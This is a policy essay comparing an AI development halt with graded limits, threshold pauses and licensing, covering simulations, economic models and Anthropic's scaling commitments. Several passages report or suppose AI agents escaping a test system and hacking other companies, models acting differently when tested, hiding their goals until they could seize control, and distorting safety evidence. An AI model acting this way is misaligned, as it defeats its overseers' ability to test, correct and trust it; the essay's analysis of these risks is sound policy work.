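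Gan reports services and risk separately, but the expected-value formula can combine them by weighting the services by the chance that people survive to use them. Let V be the value of five years of AI services at full speed. Ignoring the cost of enforcement, full speed is then worth 0.25V. The version of the policy that gives up 13% of the services is worth 0.92 × 0.87V, or 0.80V, and the version that gives up less is worth 0.88V. Five years of services is a crude measure of a good future, but by this measure both versions are more than three times as good as full speed.

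The government cannot keep both promises if productivity is below 0.57 of the fitted value, whatever rule it chooses. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times the ceiling, so researchers must halve it almost six times. At the fitted productivity, each halving takes at least 2.9 months even if all computing power goes to safety, so the full reduction takes at least 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, the usual 18 plus 12 of delay. At 0.57 of the fitted productivity, safety research would take all 30 months and leave no computing power for development. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan has neither found a policy that works nor proved that there is none.

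In the model, raising safety's share of computing power from 5% to 100%, a 20-fold increase, speeds up learning only 2.7 times. Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power, because developers also learn by watching the models they have already released, and the other half has diminishing returns to computing power.

These thresholds stayed at 0.57 and 0.69 when Gan reran the scenario with full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5% instead of 75%, tightening the ceiling in proportion. So someone who thinks catastrophe is much less likely faces the same question about safety research. The loss to customers is more sensitive to the scenario's assumptions. If full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, the policy that removed 13% of five-year services removes 43%.

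### Where supporters of a halt would object

Learn-then-replay works because what researchers learn from a weaker AI keeps protecting them from stronger ones. If half of that knowledge became useless as capability rose, the policy would need research productivity slightly above the fitted value. Kokotajlo thinks there may be several paradigm shifts before superintelligence, any of which could make earlier findings obsolete. MIRI is even more pessimistic.

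The model also ends before superintelligence arrives. Gan assumes that the danger is over once AI reaches the top-expert level, for example because an AI that is still under control can help align its successors. Soares distrusts this step most. Gan also tests versions in which some danger continues afterwards, and graded limits still help, but even in these versions AI never becomes more capable than the top-expert level. The 8% is therefore only the risk incurred in reaching that level, and a supporter of a halt could accept the figure and still expect a disaster later.

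Gan also assumes that developers obey the rules and that assessors can measure the hazard. Measuring the hazard may be the hardest part of applying a risk ceiling in practice.

### What happens if safety research is weaker

Gan also tests simpler rules. Compute floors, which the AI Futures Project proposed, set minimum shares of computing power for different uses. In this version, 25% goes to safety, about 8% to capabilities and the rest to customers. One kind of pause moves the freed computing power into safety research, and another gives all computing power to customers. The lag rule lets developers use only older models for AI research. Each rule uses a year of delay, and Gan adjusts the hazards so that full-speed development always carries a 75% risk.

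| Rule | Fitted productivity | Half of it | A quarter of it | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | 16% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Pause, with freed compute going to safety | 20% | 40% | 54% | 70% |
| Pause, with all compute going to customers | 63% | 67% | 69% | 70% |
| Lag on the models used for AI research | 68% | 81% | 87% | 92% |
| Risk ceiling, with developers slowing only at the limit | 65% | 96% | Over 99% | Not tested |

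If safety research achieves nothing, compute floors raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Takeoff lasts 30 months instead of 18, and developers spend the extra time operating dangerous models without getting better at controlling them. The lag adds more, 16.8 points, because it slows developers near the end, when the models are most dangerous.

In Gan's model, a pause near the start lowers the risk by about five points even if nobody learns anything during it. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so developers afterwards pass more quickly through the levels with the highest state hazard. This is a strange argument for a pause, and it depends on speed being harmless in itself. If hazard rises more than in proportion to speed, the rush after a pause could increase the risk, which is the usual worry about a compute overhang. Even in Gan's model, a year-long pause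 in which nobody learns anything raises the risk if it starts after about month 13.

The AI Futures Project's preferred rule does poorly in this simulation (bottom row). Developers go at full speed until they reach the ceiling, and only then slow down and put more into safety. By then they are operating a dangerous model, and they have to stay close to the limit for months. A limit on monthly risk also does little to limit the total risk. A hazard of 0.0492 a month would add up to a 77% chance of catastrophe over 30 months, slightly more than at full speed.

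However, the trouble comes from how developers respond to the ceiling. If they did their safety research first, as in learn-then-replay, they could meet the same ceiling with an overall risk of 2% to 8%. The AI Futures Project also expects a ceiling to have benefits that Gan leaves out. It would give companies a reason to withdraw a model they had caught misbehaving, to pay for safer designs, and to have AI monitors watch for rogue agents. These could lower the state hazard without a slowdown. So the simulation is a stronger argument against a ceiling that lets companies put off safety work until they reach it than against ceilings in general.

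### Slowing early or late

The AI Futures Project wants most of the slowdown to come late. It objects to fixed compute shares because most of the extra time they provide comes at low levels of capability, when AI is less dangerous and less useful as a research assistant. On this view, a month with smarter AI is worth more because the AI can help with both alignment and governance.

Gan finds the opposite in the basic scenario. Early research lowers the risk in every later month, and waiting adds little risk because the AI of the time is fairly safe. Late in takeoff, most of the danger that research could have prevented has already passed, and each month of waiting is dangerous. A 12-month pause at the very start that redirects the freed computing power to safety cuts the risk from 75% to 15% if developers then return to their earlier development path. With safety research at its usual level,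 a short pause after about month 16 does more harm than good.

Pausing immediately is still best even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of takeoff. The best time moves to month nine only if half of early knowledge is also lost, and even then pausing at month nine leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for pausing at once. A threefold improvement is small compared with the billion fast researchers that Kokotajlo has in mind, and a larger one might well favor a later pause. But in these cases a government loses little by pausing too early and can make matters worse by pausing too late.

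### The same arithmetic for a full halt

Gan does not model a full halt, but the same numbers allow a rough comparison. A halt removes step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues because people keep using existing AI. State hazard is a little under 3% a year at the level of the Automated Coder, before any safety research. MIRI's draft would stop development at a much lower level, where state hazard should be smaller.

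If safety research continues during the halt at the fitted productivity, the hazard falls so quickly that the total risk stays below 3% however long the halt lasts. Graded limits that leave an 8% risk would then achieve more than 90% of the halt's risk reduction, and the critics' premise would easily hold.

At half the fitted productivity, a halt leaves a risk of about 5%. Compute floors, or a pause that redirects the freed computing power to safety, leave about 40%, so they achieve only half of the halt's reduction. At a quarter of the fitted productivity, they achieve a third of it or less. The critics' premise that graded limits achieve most of the reduction therefore stops being true, for limits that last a year, at roughly half the fitted productivity, and the fitted value itself began as an example.

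Longer limits can make up for slow research. Even if research were only a quarter as productive as the fitted estimate, a ten-year pause followed by normal development would cut the risk from 75% to about 19%. The extra time is a large advantage of an international slowdown over a purely American one, which could last only about a year. A participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion thinks that heavy restrictions on the supply of computing power could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios, even if algorithms kept improving.

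If research achieves nothing, a halt is still clearly safer while it lasts. A halt at the level of the Automated Coder would take nearly 50 years to build up as much hazard as full-speed development does in 18 months. But all the step hazard would remain when the halt ended, so the halt would only postpone the danger unless the time brought some other kind of help. One supporter of a long halt suggests using it to raise human intelligence, so that wiser people can decide what to do about AI. One of Plan A's authors replied that doing this for the whole population would be almost impossible within 30 years.

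Critics of a halt can therefore describe a plausible case where graded limits capture nearly all of the benefit while giving up only a modest amount of AI's services. They cannot show that this is the actual case, because it depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Supporters of a halt have a good reply if they think that studying today's AI teaches researchers little about controlling superintelligence. But the more pessimistic they are about safety research, the longer their halt has to last, and the more they need some other way to end it safely.

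Better measurements would help settle this, and would be useful even to people who have already chosen graded limits. In Gan's scenario, a government that could rule out productivity below the fitted value, rather than only below 0.69 times that value, could keep the same two promises while giving up 4.1% of five-year services instead of 13%. It would need to know how much a given piece of safety research lowers the hazard, and how much of that protection remains when the next model is stronger.

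## Whether licensing and threshold pauses would act in time

A threshold pause also depends on a measurement, but of the models themselves. Someone has to notice that a model is dangerous while it is still possible to stop.

### The case for waiting for evidence

A threshold can be concrete. For self-copying, evaluators might list subtasks, and a developer would have to stop once its model could do 80% of them with 80% reliability. If AI turns out to be less dangerous than the pessimists expect, the pause never comes and development is barely delayed, whereas a full halt would cause the same delay whether or not the danger is real.

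Supporters also think a later pause would be more useful. Researchers would have stronger models to study, and regulators would have had some practice. A frightening test result should make governments willing to keep a pause in place for longer, so one that starts late might provide more research time than an early one with weak support. A later pause is also easier to agree on, because most people accept that nobody should build a very dangerous AI, even if they disagree about whether anyone is close to building one.

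In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI somewhere between 10% and 90% if developers built advanced AI soon and much as they were then doing. If everyone shared his views, he wrote, the world would pause at once and also stop work on better algorithms and on more of the chips used for training. Since not everyone did, he feared that campaigning for a pause would produce a partial one. For instance, a ban on large training runs that left chips and algorithms alone might end in a sudden leap in AI capabilities.

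Karnofsky backed responsible scaling policies, in which a company says in advance which AI abilities would make it stop and which protections would let it continue. People who think the danger is remote can accept such a rule because they expect never to trigger it. Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

How reliable would the tests have to be? The invented example from earlier gives a rough idea. Let m be the chance that a threshold fails to stop development in time. Suppose a miss leaves the full-speed risk, while a timely pause is as safe as a halt. Then

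π = m × (full-speed risk) + (1 − m) × (risk under a halt)

When the full-speed risk is 20%, the threshold pause has a higher expected value than the halt as long as it misses less than about 47% of the time. When the risk is 80%, that limit falls to about 11%, so a pessimist needs a much more reliable test than an optimist does. Most of the pessimists' objections are reasons to think that the miss rate, m, is high.

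### What the economics of gradual adoption supports

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies when it makes sense to adopt a dangerous technology slowly. Its model economy has many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new one might be disaster-prone. If it is, the disaster comes at a random time and damages every sector using the new technology, and some of those sectors cannot switch back.

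Let μ be the probability that the technology is disaster-prone, λ the yearly rate at which the disaster would then arrive, and η the chance that a sector gets stuck. Each quiet year is mild evidence of safety, so μ falls:

Change in μ per year = −λμ(1 − μ)

A sector should switch to the new technology when

Gain from using it now > μ × λ × η × (loss from being stuck with it after a disaster)

In the paper's example, μ starts at 20%, a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear, and half of the sectors using the technology would be stuck. The damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year, and the discount rate is 4%. With these numbers, the rule gives the following path.

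| Years without a disaster | μ | Sectors that should have switched, if the new technology improves 2.6% a year | The same, at 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |

Full adoption takes about 40 years in the first case and almost 60 in the second. The better technology spreads more slowly because a disaster does more damage when the technology is more capable, and because waiting matters less when the technology grows almost as fast as people discount the future. At 3.8% growth, a year's delay loses only about 0.2% of the total value of the technology's output, compared with 1.4% at 2.6% growth.

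Private firms would go faster than this because they bear only part of the damage. As one remedy, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it has a good record in the others, which amounts to licensing by use.

This supports graded limits, but not the version in which developers continue until a test goes badly. The model starts with caution and relaxes it after years without bad news, whereas a threshold pause starts with freedom and adds caution after bad news. The model also concerns the use of a technology rather than its development, so the technology keeps improving on schedule while sectors wait to use it.

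More importantly, years without a disaster are informative in the model only because a disaster could strike at any time, however capable the technology is. If AI can cause a catastrophe only above some capability level that nobody has reached, λ is zero and μ stays at 20% until then, so society reaches that level knowing no more than it did at the start. The world also survives a disaster in the model, and half the affected sectors go back to the old technology, which none could do after an AI takeover.

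*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) analyzes a policy closer to those in dispute. In its model, society learns about a technology both by scaling it up and by waiting. The paper recommends an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far firms may advance the technology by each date but lets them go slower. The regulator sets the cap by working out how it would develop the technology itself, given what it knows, and revises the cap as evidence comes in.

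They prove that this policy gives the best worst-case result when the regulator doesn't know what the firm has learned or how reckless it is. The firm in the model knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks. If even this firm chooses to stay below the speed limit, its reason ought to satisfy the regulator too. If it wants to go faster, the limit stops it. They also prove that the speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that a regulator would have no reason to abandon later. This is useful because a pause is easy to promise while the threshold is still far off.

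But the speed limit, like the threshold pause, relies on being able to stop later. Restraint now is valuable because bad news might arrive later, and developers can hold the technology at its current level but never take it back to a lower one. If the first clear bad news is an AI that has already taken control, nobody will be able to stop it. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 call for a pause looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling them up had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, the month before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked other companies.

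A pause that starts late also has to last longer. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models risk as depending on how far capability has run ahead of safety. Developers can advance at any speed from 0 to 1, while the safe level of capability rises at a constant speed g. The danger continues after they stop, because existing models remain too capable until safety catches up. If g is 0.25, each month at top speed beyond the safe level widens the gap by 0.75, which takes three months of pausing to close.

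### Whether tests would catch the danger

It's much harder for tests to show that a model can't do something dangerous than to show that it can, because the evaluators may not have found the right instructions or given it the right tools. A model can also become more capable after its tests. Karnofsky worried about improvements that let people do more with an existing model without training a new one. If thieves had already copied the weights, a model that had passed every test might become dangerous later, and nobody would be able to pause it. Intentions are harder to test than abilities, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

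The usual reply is that regulators could leave a margin for error by ordering a pause when a model passes a handful of the worrying tasks, long before it can do the whole job. This makes them less likely to miss a dangerous model but more likely to pause unnecessarily, so it loses some of the benefit that made a threshold attractive.

The evidence on detection is mixed so far. OpenAI discovered that its agents had broken out of their test system, and the world got a warning without a catastrophe, as supporters of thresholds hope will happen. But the agents broke out during a test, so a scheme that relies on testing has to allow for the possibility that the test itself is dangerous.

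Testing for misuse seems to be improving. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of matching the hundreds of outsiders it pays to find ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that an automated system met the goal in October, almost three months early. The company graded its own work, but it could at least compare the system with human experts. It is hard to think of a similar benchmark for testing a model's own aims.

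Anthropic has also crossed a threshold that matters more for loss of control. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets it at the point where AI could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or where AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if tripling both computing power and efficiency would normally give developers a ninefold improvement in a year, they would instead get an 81-fold improvement.

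*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in autumn 2026 that it met this threshold. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. So in this case people inside and outside the company did notice the speed-up, but it was already happening. A threshold based on the pace of progress will often be met only after a speed-up has begun.

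### Whether safety methods would carry over to stronger models

If the tests do work and a developer has to stop, it must show that it can manage the danger before it continues. MIRI mainly disagrees with this step. Developers can try out a safety method only on models that could not take control if the method failed. The first model that could take control is a new case, and if the method fails then, nobody gets a second try. For example, supervision that relies on humans checking an AI's reasoning might stop working when the AI becomes too clever for them to follow.

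Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, takes nearly the opposite view. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and restrain their models, and that the right choices can make it very small. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this the operational excellence theory of alignment. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, but objects that Amodei asserts the rest without arguing for it. He considers even Anthropic's best current practices woefully inadequate for superintelligence.

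One way to reduce the problem is to take small steps. Karnofsky would end a pause once it was clear how to advance by a limited amount with negligible risk, and would start another before developers had advanced that far. Each model would then be fairly similar to the last, so methods that worked on one would be more likely to work on the next.

However small the steps are, one of them must give AI the ability to seize control. Supporters of graded limits can answer that a model only just able to do it would probably try clumsily and fail, which would warn everyone else. That could well happen if the AI acts as soon as it has any chance, but waiting for better odds would be a cleverer plan. Kokotajlo worries about AIs that would wait in this way, hiding their goals until they no longer need to.

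### What Anthropic's promise to pause was worth

Defenders of a shutdown also object that regulators would face constant pressure to approve the next model, whereas a halt needs only one decision. Supporters of thresholds reply that governments already administer far more complicated regulations. They do, but few involve a technology that changes this quickly. Company policies give some idea of how a promise to pause holds up under pressure.

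Anthropic published its first responsible scaling policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if scaling outpaces safety work.

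That commitment lasted until February 24, 2026, when Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0, which it described as an update that would keep what had worked and improve the rest. The policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide list on its own. It has kept some commitments that apply only if it is confident its competitors are doing the same.

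Anthropic's stated reason for giving up the promise is that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen, so it gave up the promise because of a conflict it only expected.

People disagree about how firm the promise ever was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, grants that the old policy easily gave the impression that Anthropic had committed to pausing unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. One reader replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. Outsiders should not put much weight on a promise if the company's own employees can't agree on whether it was made.

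In November 2026, nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic slowed down anyway. It delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks. The delay runs to January, and the company said it would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. It also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, as Constantin reports. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were on their way. Amodei said the delay had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That is a good result for a pause, but it also suggests that many security issues had gone unfixed before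 it.

Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research aimed at improving later ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and the AI Futures Project's version of the rule would last nine months. The Straits Times sees the choice of a shorter period as a sign that Anthropic is under pressure to keep up with its rivals and satisfy its investors. Amodei calls the waiting period an experiment and says it may get longer. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that shareholders don't always punish caution.

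Critics of voluntary thresholds can point out that Anthropic gave up its promise when keeping it began to look disadvantageous. The company's defenders can reply that it then delayed a model by six weeks when no promise required it to, even though, as Amodei says, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is still short compared with the year of research in Gan's scenarios, and nobody outside Anthropic can make it wait longer. At the threshold it has now reached, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe themselves and that even state-backed thieves could not use them to cause one. An authority with legal powers could make this a condition for continuing.

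Karnofsky hoped in 2023 that company policies would serve as a minimum for regulation rather than replace it. To some extent they did, since GovAI traces parts of California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act to such policies.

### Whether a licensing authority could block a model

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that the licensing scheme Amodei proposed in June 2026 would go further than President Trump's executive order on AI. At the end of November, Amodei was still asking Congress for a law.

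The US government has shown that it can quickly restrict a leading company's models. That same June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. The department cited national security concerns without defining them, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The order is a poor template for licensing, though, because a developer cannot prepare for an unstated standard, and the public cannot tell whether the government has applied it fairly.

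Even a well-run authority might check models too late. Checking a model before release makes sense if the danger is that criminals will use it to design a virus, but loss of control can start earlier, inside the company. Anthropic expects that in the near term, the AIs with the best opportunity for sabotage will be those that AI companies use heavily themselves, since these could influence how the company trains their successors and what evidence it sees about their safety. OpenAI's agents escaped before anyone had released them, so a regulator who could only refuse a release could not have prevented it.

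Amodei's proposals have moved in this direction. His November outline would require companies to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or begin to use it internally. It would also give outside evaluators much the same access as employees and legally limit how soon a new model could help build the next one. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to be liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they followed the rules. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with him on both points.

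Anthropic suggested in its roadmap that rules against deploying dangerous models may need to be paired with rules on the pace of research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans to publish a framework for this in January 2027. If Anthropic is right, a license to release a model can't replace a threshold pause, and the authority would also need power over training and internal use.

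### Whether AI could do the safety work during a pause

Much of the case for pausing late is that stronger models would help researchers solve alignment. Pessimists doubt that these models would help with the most important part, which is ensuring that a much smarter successor shares people's goals. An AI can try thousands of ways around a safety filter, and people can see which ones succeed. They have no such way to check a successor's goals, and a wrong answer might look as convincing as a right one. Soares therefore expects people who rely on AI for alignment research to settle on wrong answers.

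Anthropic considers it a serious possibility that once AI can automate AI research, it will also do much of the analysis behind the company's risk assessments and be able to conceal or distort the evidence. Its policy therefore calls for very high standards of evidence once AI has that capability. It doesn't say how humans would meet those standards if they could no longer do the analysis themselves.

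Defenders of a late pause can reply that working on alignment without AI's help would be worse. Kokotajlo thinks even a decade would probably be too short that way. Researchers could also give AI the parts of the work they can check and do the rest themselves. How well this would work depends on whether alignment can be broken into pieces that humans can check one at a time, and nobody knows whether it can.

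### What a threshold would need

A threshold works only if dangerous abilities show up in tests before a model can use them to take control, and if the time between the two is long enough to run the tests, argue about the results and enforce a decision. In Gan's scenario, developers at full speed cross the upper half of the capability range in three months. A regulator who took three months to react to a model at the halfway point would issue the order as the top-expert AI arrived. The speed limits that Amodei and the AI Futures Project propose would help by giving the regulator more time.

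The other way to gain time is to set the threshold lower. But a lower threshold blocks more useful development, and a low enough one is a halt. Karnofsky thought in 2023 that it was already hard to rule out a catastrophic risk from models only modestly larger than those that existed. Anyone who thinks the same about the much stronger models of 2026, and also wants a safety margin, would have to favor stopping development now. The two sides would then disagree more about where the danger begins than about what kind of rule to have.

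A halt doesn't avoid the difficult judgment either, because somebody has to decide when it is safe to resume. MIRI's draft leaves this to experts, who would have to agree that their methods work on a superintelligence without having one to test them on. They might have decades to prepare, far longer than any regulator would get under a threshold. But unless the halt is permanent, somebody will eventually have to approve the first model that could take control, and no earlier test will have settled whether it would.

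## Lives lost while medical advances wait

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease or old age. If superintelligence could cure most of what kills them, each year of delay would mean up to 62 million preventable deaths. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) defends faster development largely because medicine and economic growth could benefit the billions of people alive today.

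Those deaths can be roughly compared with the risk of extinction. The world has about eight billion people, so each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. By number of deaths alone, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points. In the AI Futures Project's example, roughly a year of extra time lowers the risk by 35 points, more than 40 times that threshold. The 2022 estimate of about 1% for a one-year delay is only slightly above it.

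A count of deaths leaves out how many years each person loses. Someone who dies in a catastrophe at 20 loses more years than someone who dies of cancer at 85, and people saved by superintelligence might live for centuries.

### The comparison with surgery

The strongest version of the medical argument is based on the years of life lost while medical advances wait. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. A person who refuses to play is safe, but nearly everyone alive today will die within decades if medicine stays roughly as it is.

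He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. An operation might kill the patient. Without it, the risk of dying on any given day is small, but the patient can expect to live only a few more months. It may make sense to wait for a better surgeon, though not for very long.

Bostrom deliberately considers only the interests of people who already exist. In his simplest model, the world either launches superintelligence immediately or never does. People now alive have about 40 years left on average without it. If it kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, the chance of dying would stay at about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

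(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%

The limit depends heavily on what success would bring. If superintelligence raised the 40 years only to 60, perhaps because aging proved too hard to reverse, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the limit would be 67%.

### When to stop waiting

A choice between now and never leaves out the option that most supporters of a pause want, which is to launch later and more safely. Bostrom therefore adds time to the model. Safety research lowers the risk every year, while people go on dying of other causes. Let

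- p be the current risk that a launch kills everyone.
- r be the rate at which research lowers that risk.
- m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence, 1/40.
- m₁ be the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400.

Waiting a little longer improves everyone's odds at the launch, but some people die before it happens. Life expectancy is highest if the launch comes when these two effects balance, which is when

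p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If research lowers the risk by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the right moment comes when the risk has fallen to about 19%. A world that starts at 20% should wait eight months, and one that starts at 50% should wait more than nine years. These are some of the waits Bostrom calculates:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
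| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 0.1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 16.9 years | 58.1 years |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |

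(For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years. A reader noticed that his formula gives 31.4.)

In the 50% column, both very fast and very slow safety research favor an early launch. If the risk falls by 90% a year, researchers finish most of the useful work in under two years. If it falls by 1% a year, a decade of waiting lowers it only from 50% to about 45%, while in the model more than a fifth of the people now alive would die. The longest waits come at rates between these extremes, but for a starting risk of 50%, no rate of progress justifies waiting more than ten years.

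Bostrom cites a simpler rule that Binder published in 2021 for when to launch AI if the goal is for humanity to survive. Individual deaths don't count under this rule, so the only reason to hurry is that something else might cause extinction first. The best time to launch is when another year of safety research would raise the chance of success by the same proportion as the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. If that risk is 0.1% a year and research lowers the AI risk by 10% a year, humanity should wait until the AI risk is down to about 1%. Under Bostrom's rule, the launch would come at 19%, and the whole difference comes from counting individual deaths.

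Bostrom's rule probably exaggerates those deaths, at least in the near term. It spreads deaths evenly over 40 years of remaining life, so 2.5% of people die every year. That would be 200 million people a year, more than three times the actual number. Most people alive today are fairly young and will die much later than the model assumes. With the actual death rate of about 0.8%, launch under the rule would come when the risk was about 6% instead of 19%. The death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, so for the next couple of decades the best figure is between the two. If the rest of the model is right, the waits in the table are therefore too short.

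### Caring less about distant years

The model so far gives a year of life in the 3300s the same weight as next year. People may care less about the distant future, which Bostrom represents with a discount rate. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. This lowers the 97% limit in the choice between now and never to 44%.

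Discounting usually makes waiting more attractive, because most of the reward for a successful launch is centuries away while the chance of dying in a failed one is immediate. If life after superintelligence is much better than life before it, people again have a reason to launch sooner. Bostrom also considers a version in which extra years are worth less the more of them a person already has. This reflects the caution of most people, few of whom would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately.

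| Starting risk and yearly fall | No discounting | 3% discount rate | Also, life becomes twice as good | Also, extra years matter less and less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, falling 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | Launch now | 1.1 years |
| 50%, not falling | Launch now | Never launch | Launch now | Launch now |
| 50%, falling 1% | Launch now | 29.1 years | Launch now | 4.4 years |
| 50%, falling 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
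| 80%, falling 1% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years | 31.7 years |
| 80%, not falling | Launch now | Never launch | Never launch | Never launch |

If safety research works reasonably well, lowering the risk by 10% a year, people with quite different attitudes to the future can agree on a delay of about a decade. If it lowers the risk by only 1% a year or not at all, the answer might be anything from launching immediately to never launching, depending on those attitudes.

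In this model, launching at the best available moment is still dangerous. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the longest wait in the table, 11.3 years, ends with a launch at a risk of about 15%.

### A pause at the last moment

Bostrom's slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to speed up once developers have a system that is ready to launch, because researchers can then test that system and use its abilities in their work. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months after the system is ready, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on.

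Suppose such a system is ten years away and research lowers the risk by 5% a year until then. If the risk today is 20%, the best pause after the system is ready lasts less than four months. If it is between 50% and 99%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, which is when the rapid progress ends. If the system were ready today with a risk of 80% or more, the best pause would last 6.3 years.

In many cases it would be better to build the system sooner and then pause before launching it. If the system is five years away and the risk is 50%, the ideal is to build it immediately and pause for 1.3 years, which brings the launch forward by 3.7 years. Anyone who accepts this should oppose an early halt even though they support a pause before launch.

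Bostrom also adds safety tests to the model, with launch coming sooner if the results are good and later if they are bad. In one scenario, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk at launch from 15.4% to 16.9%. Life expectancy, adjusted for quality of life and risk aversion, still improves because the longer delays occur when the tests show they are needed. This supports the flexibility of a threshold pause, provided that governments act on the results.

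The argument for building an advanced system quickly and then pausing before launch has a serious weakness. Bostrom's main scenarios assume that a finished system poses no danger until developers launch it. A supporter of a halt would answer that building the system is the dangerous step, since it might escape from the laboratory, as OpenAI's agents did from their test system. Bostrom comes closest to this worry in a variation where the death rate doubles once the system exists. The best pause is then shorter, because people are at greater risk while they wait, and rushing to build the system is less attractive. The danger of operating such systems is part of the reason an early pause does better in Gan's model.

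### What the model implies for a halt

Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Still, his formula can be combined with the forecasts from earlier sections. Lifland expects a 75% risk of AI takeover in a race and 28% under Plan A, which delays superintelligence by about ten years. If the whole difference came from the extra time, the risk would be falling by about 9% a year. Treating a takeover as the death of everyone, and ignoring discounting, people alive today would have the following life expectancy:

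| Delay | Risk at launch | Expected years of life left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 350 |
| 10 years | 28% | 790 |
| 14 years | 19% | 810 |
| 30 years | 4% | 660 |
| 50 years | 0.5% | 430 |

The best delay is about 14 years. The same calculation gives about nine years with either Greenblatt's or Kokotajlo's estimates. So if these forecasters are roughly right about the danger, a slowdown on the scale of Plan A is close to ideal for people now alive, even if we give future generations no weight. A 50-year halt is much worse than such a slowdown but still better than a race.

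These figures are crude. People might survive an AI takeover, which would make moving quickly less dangerous, and part of Plan A's benefit comes from inspections and regulation rather than extra time. The table is also based on the assumption that researchers learn as fast during a halt as under Plan A, which the AI Futures Project doubts.

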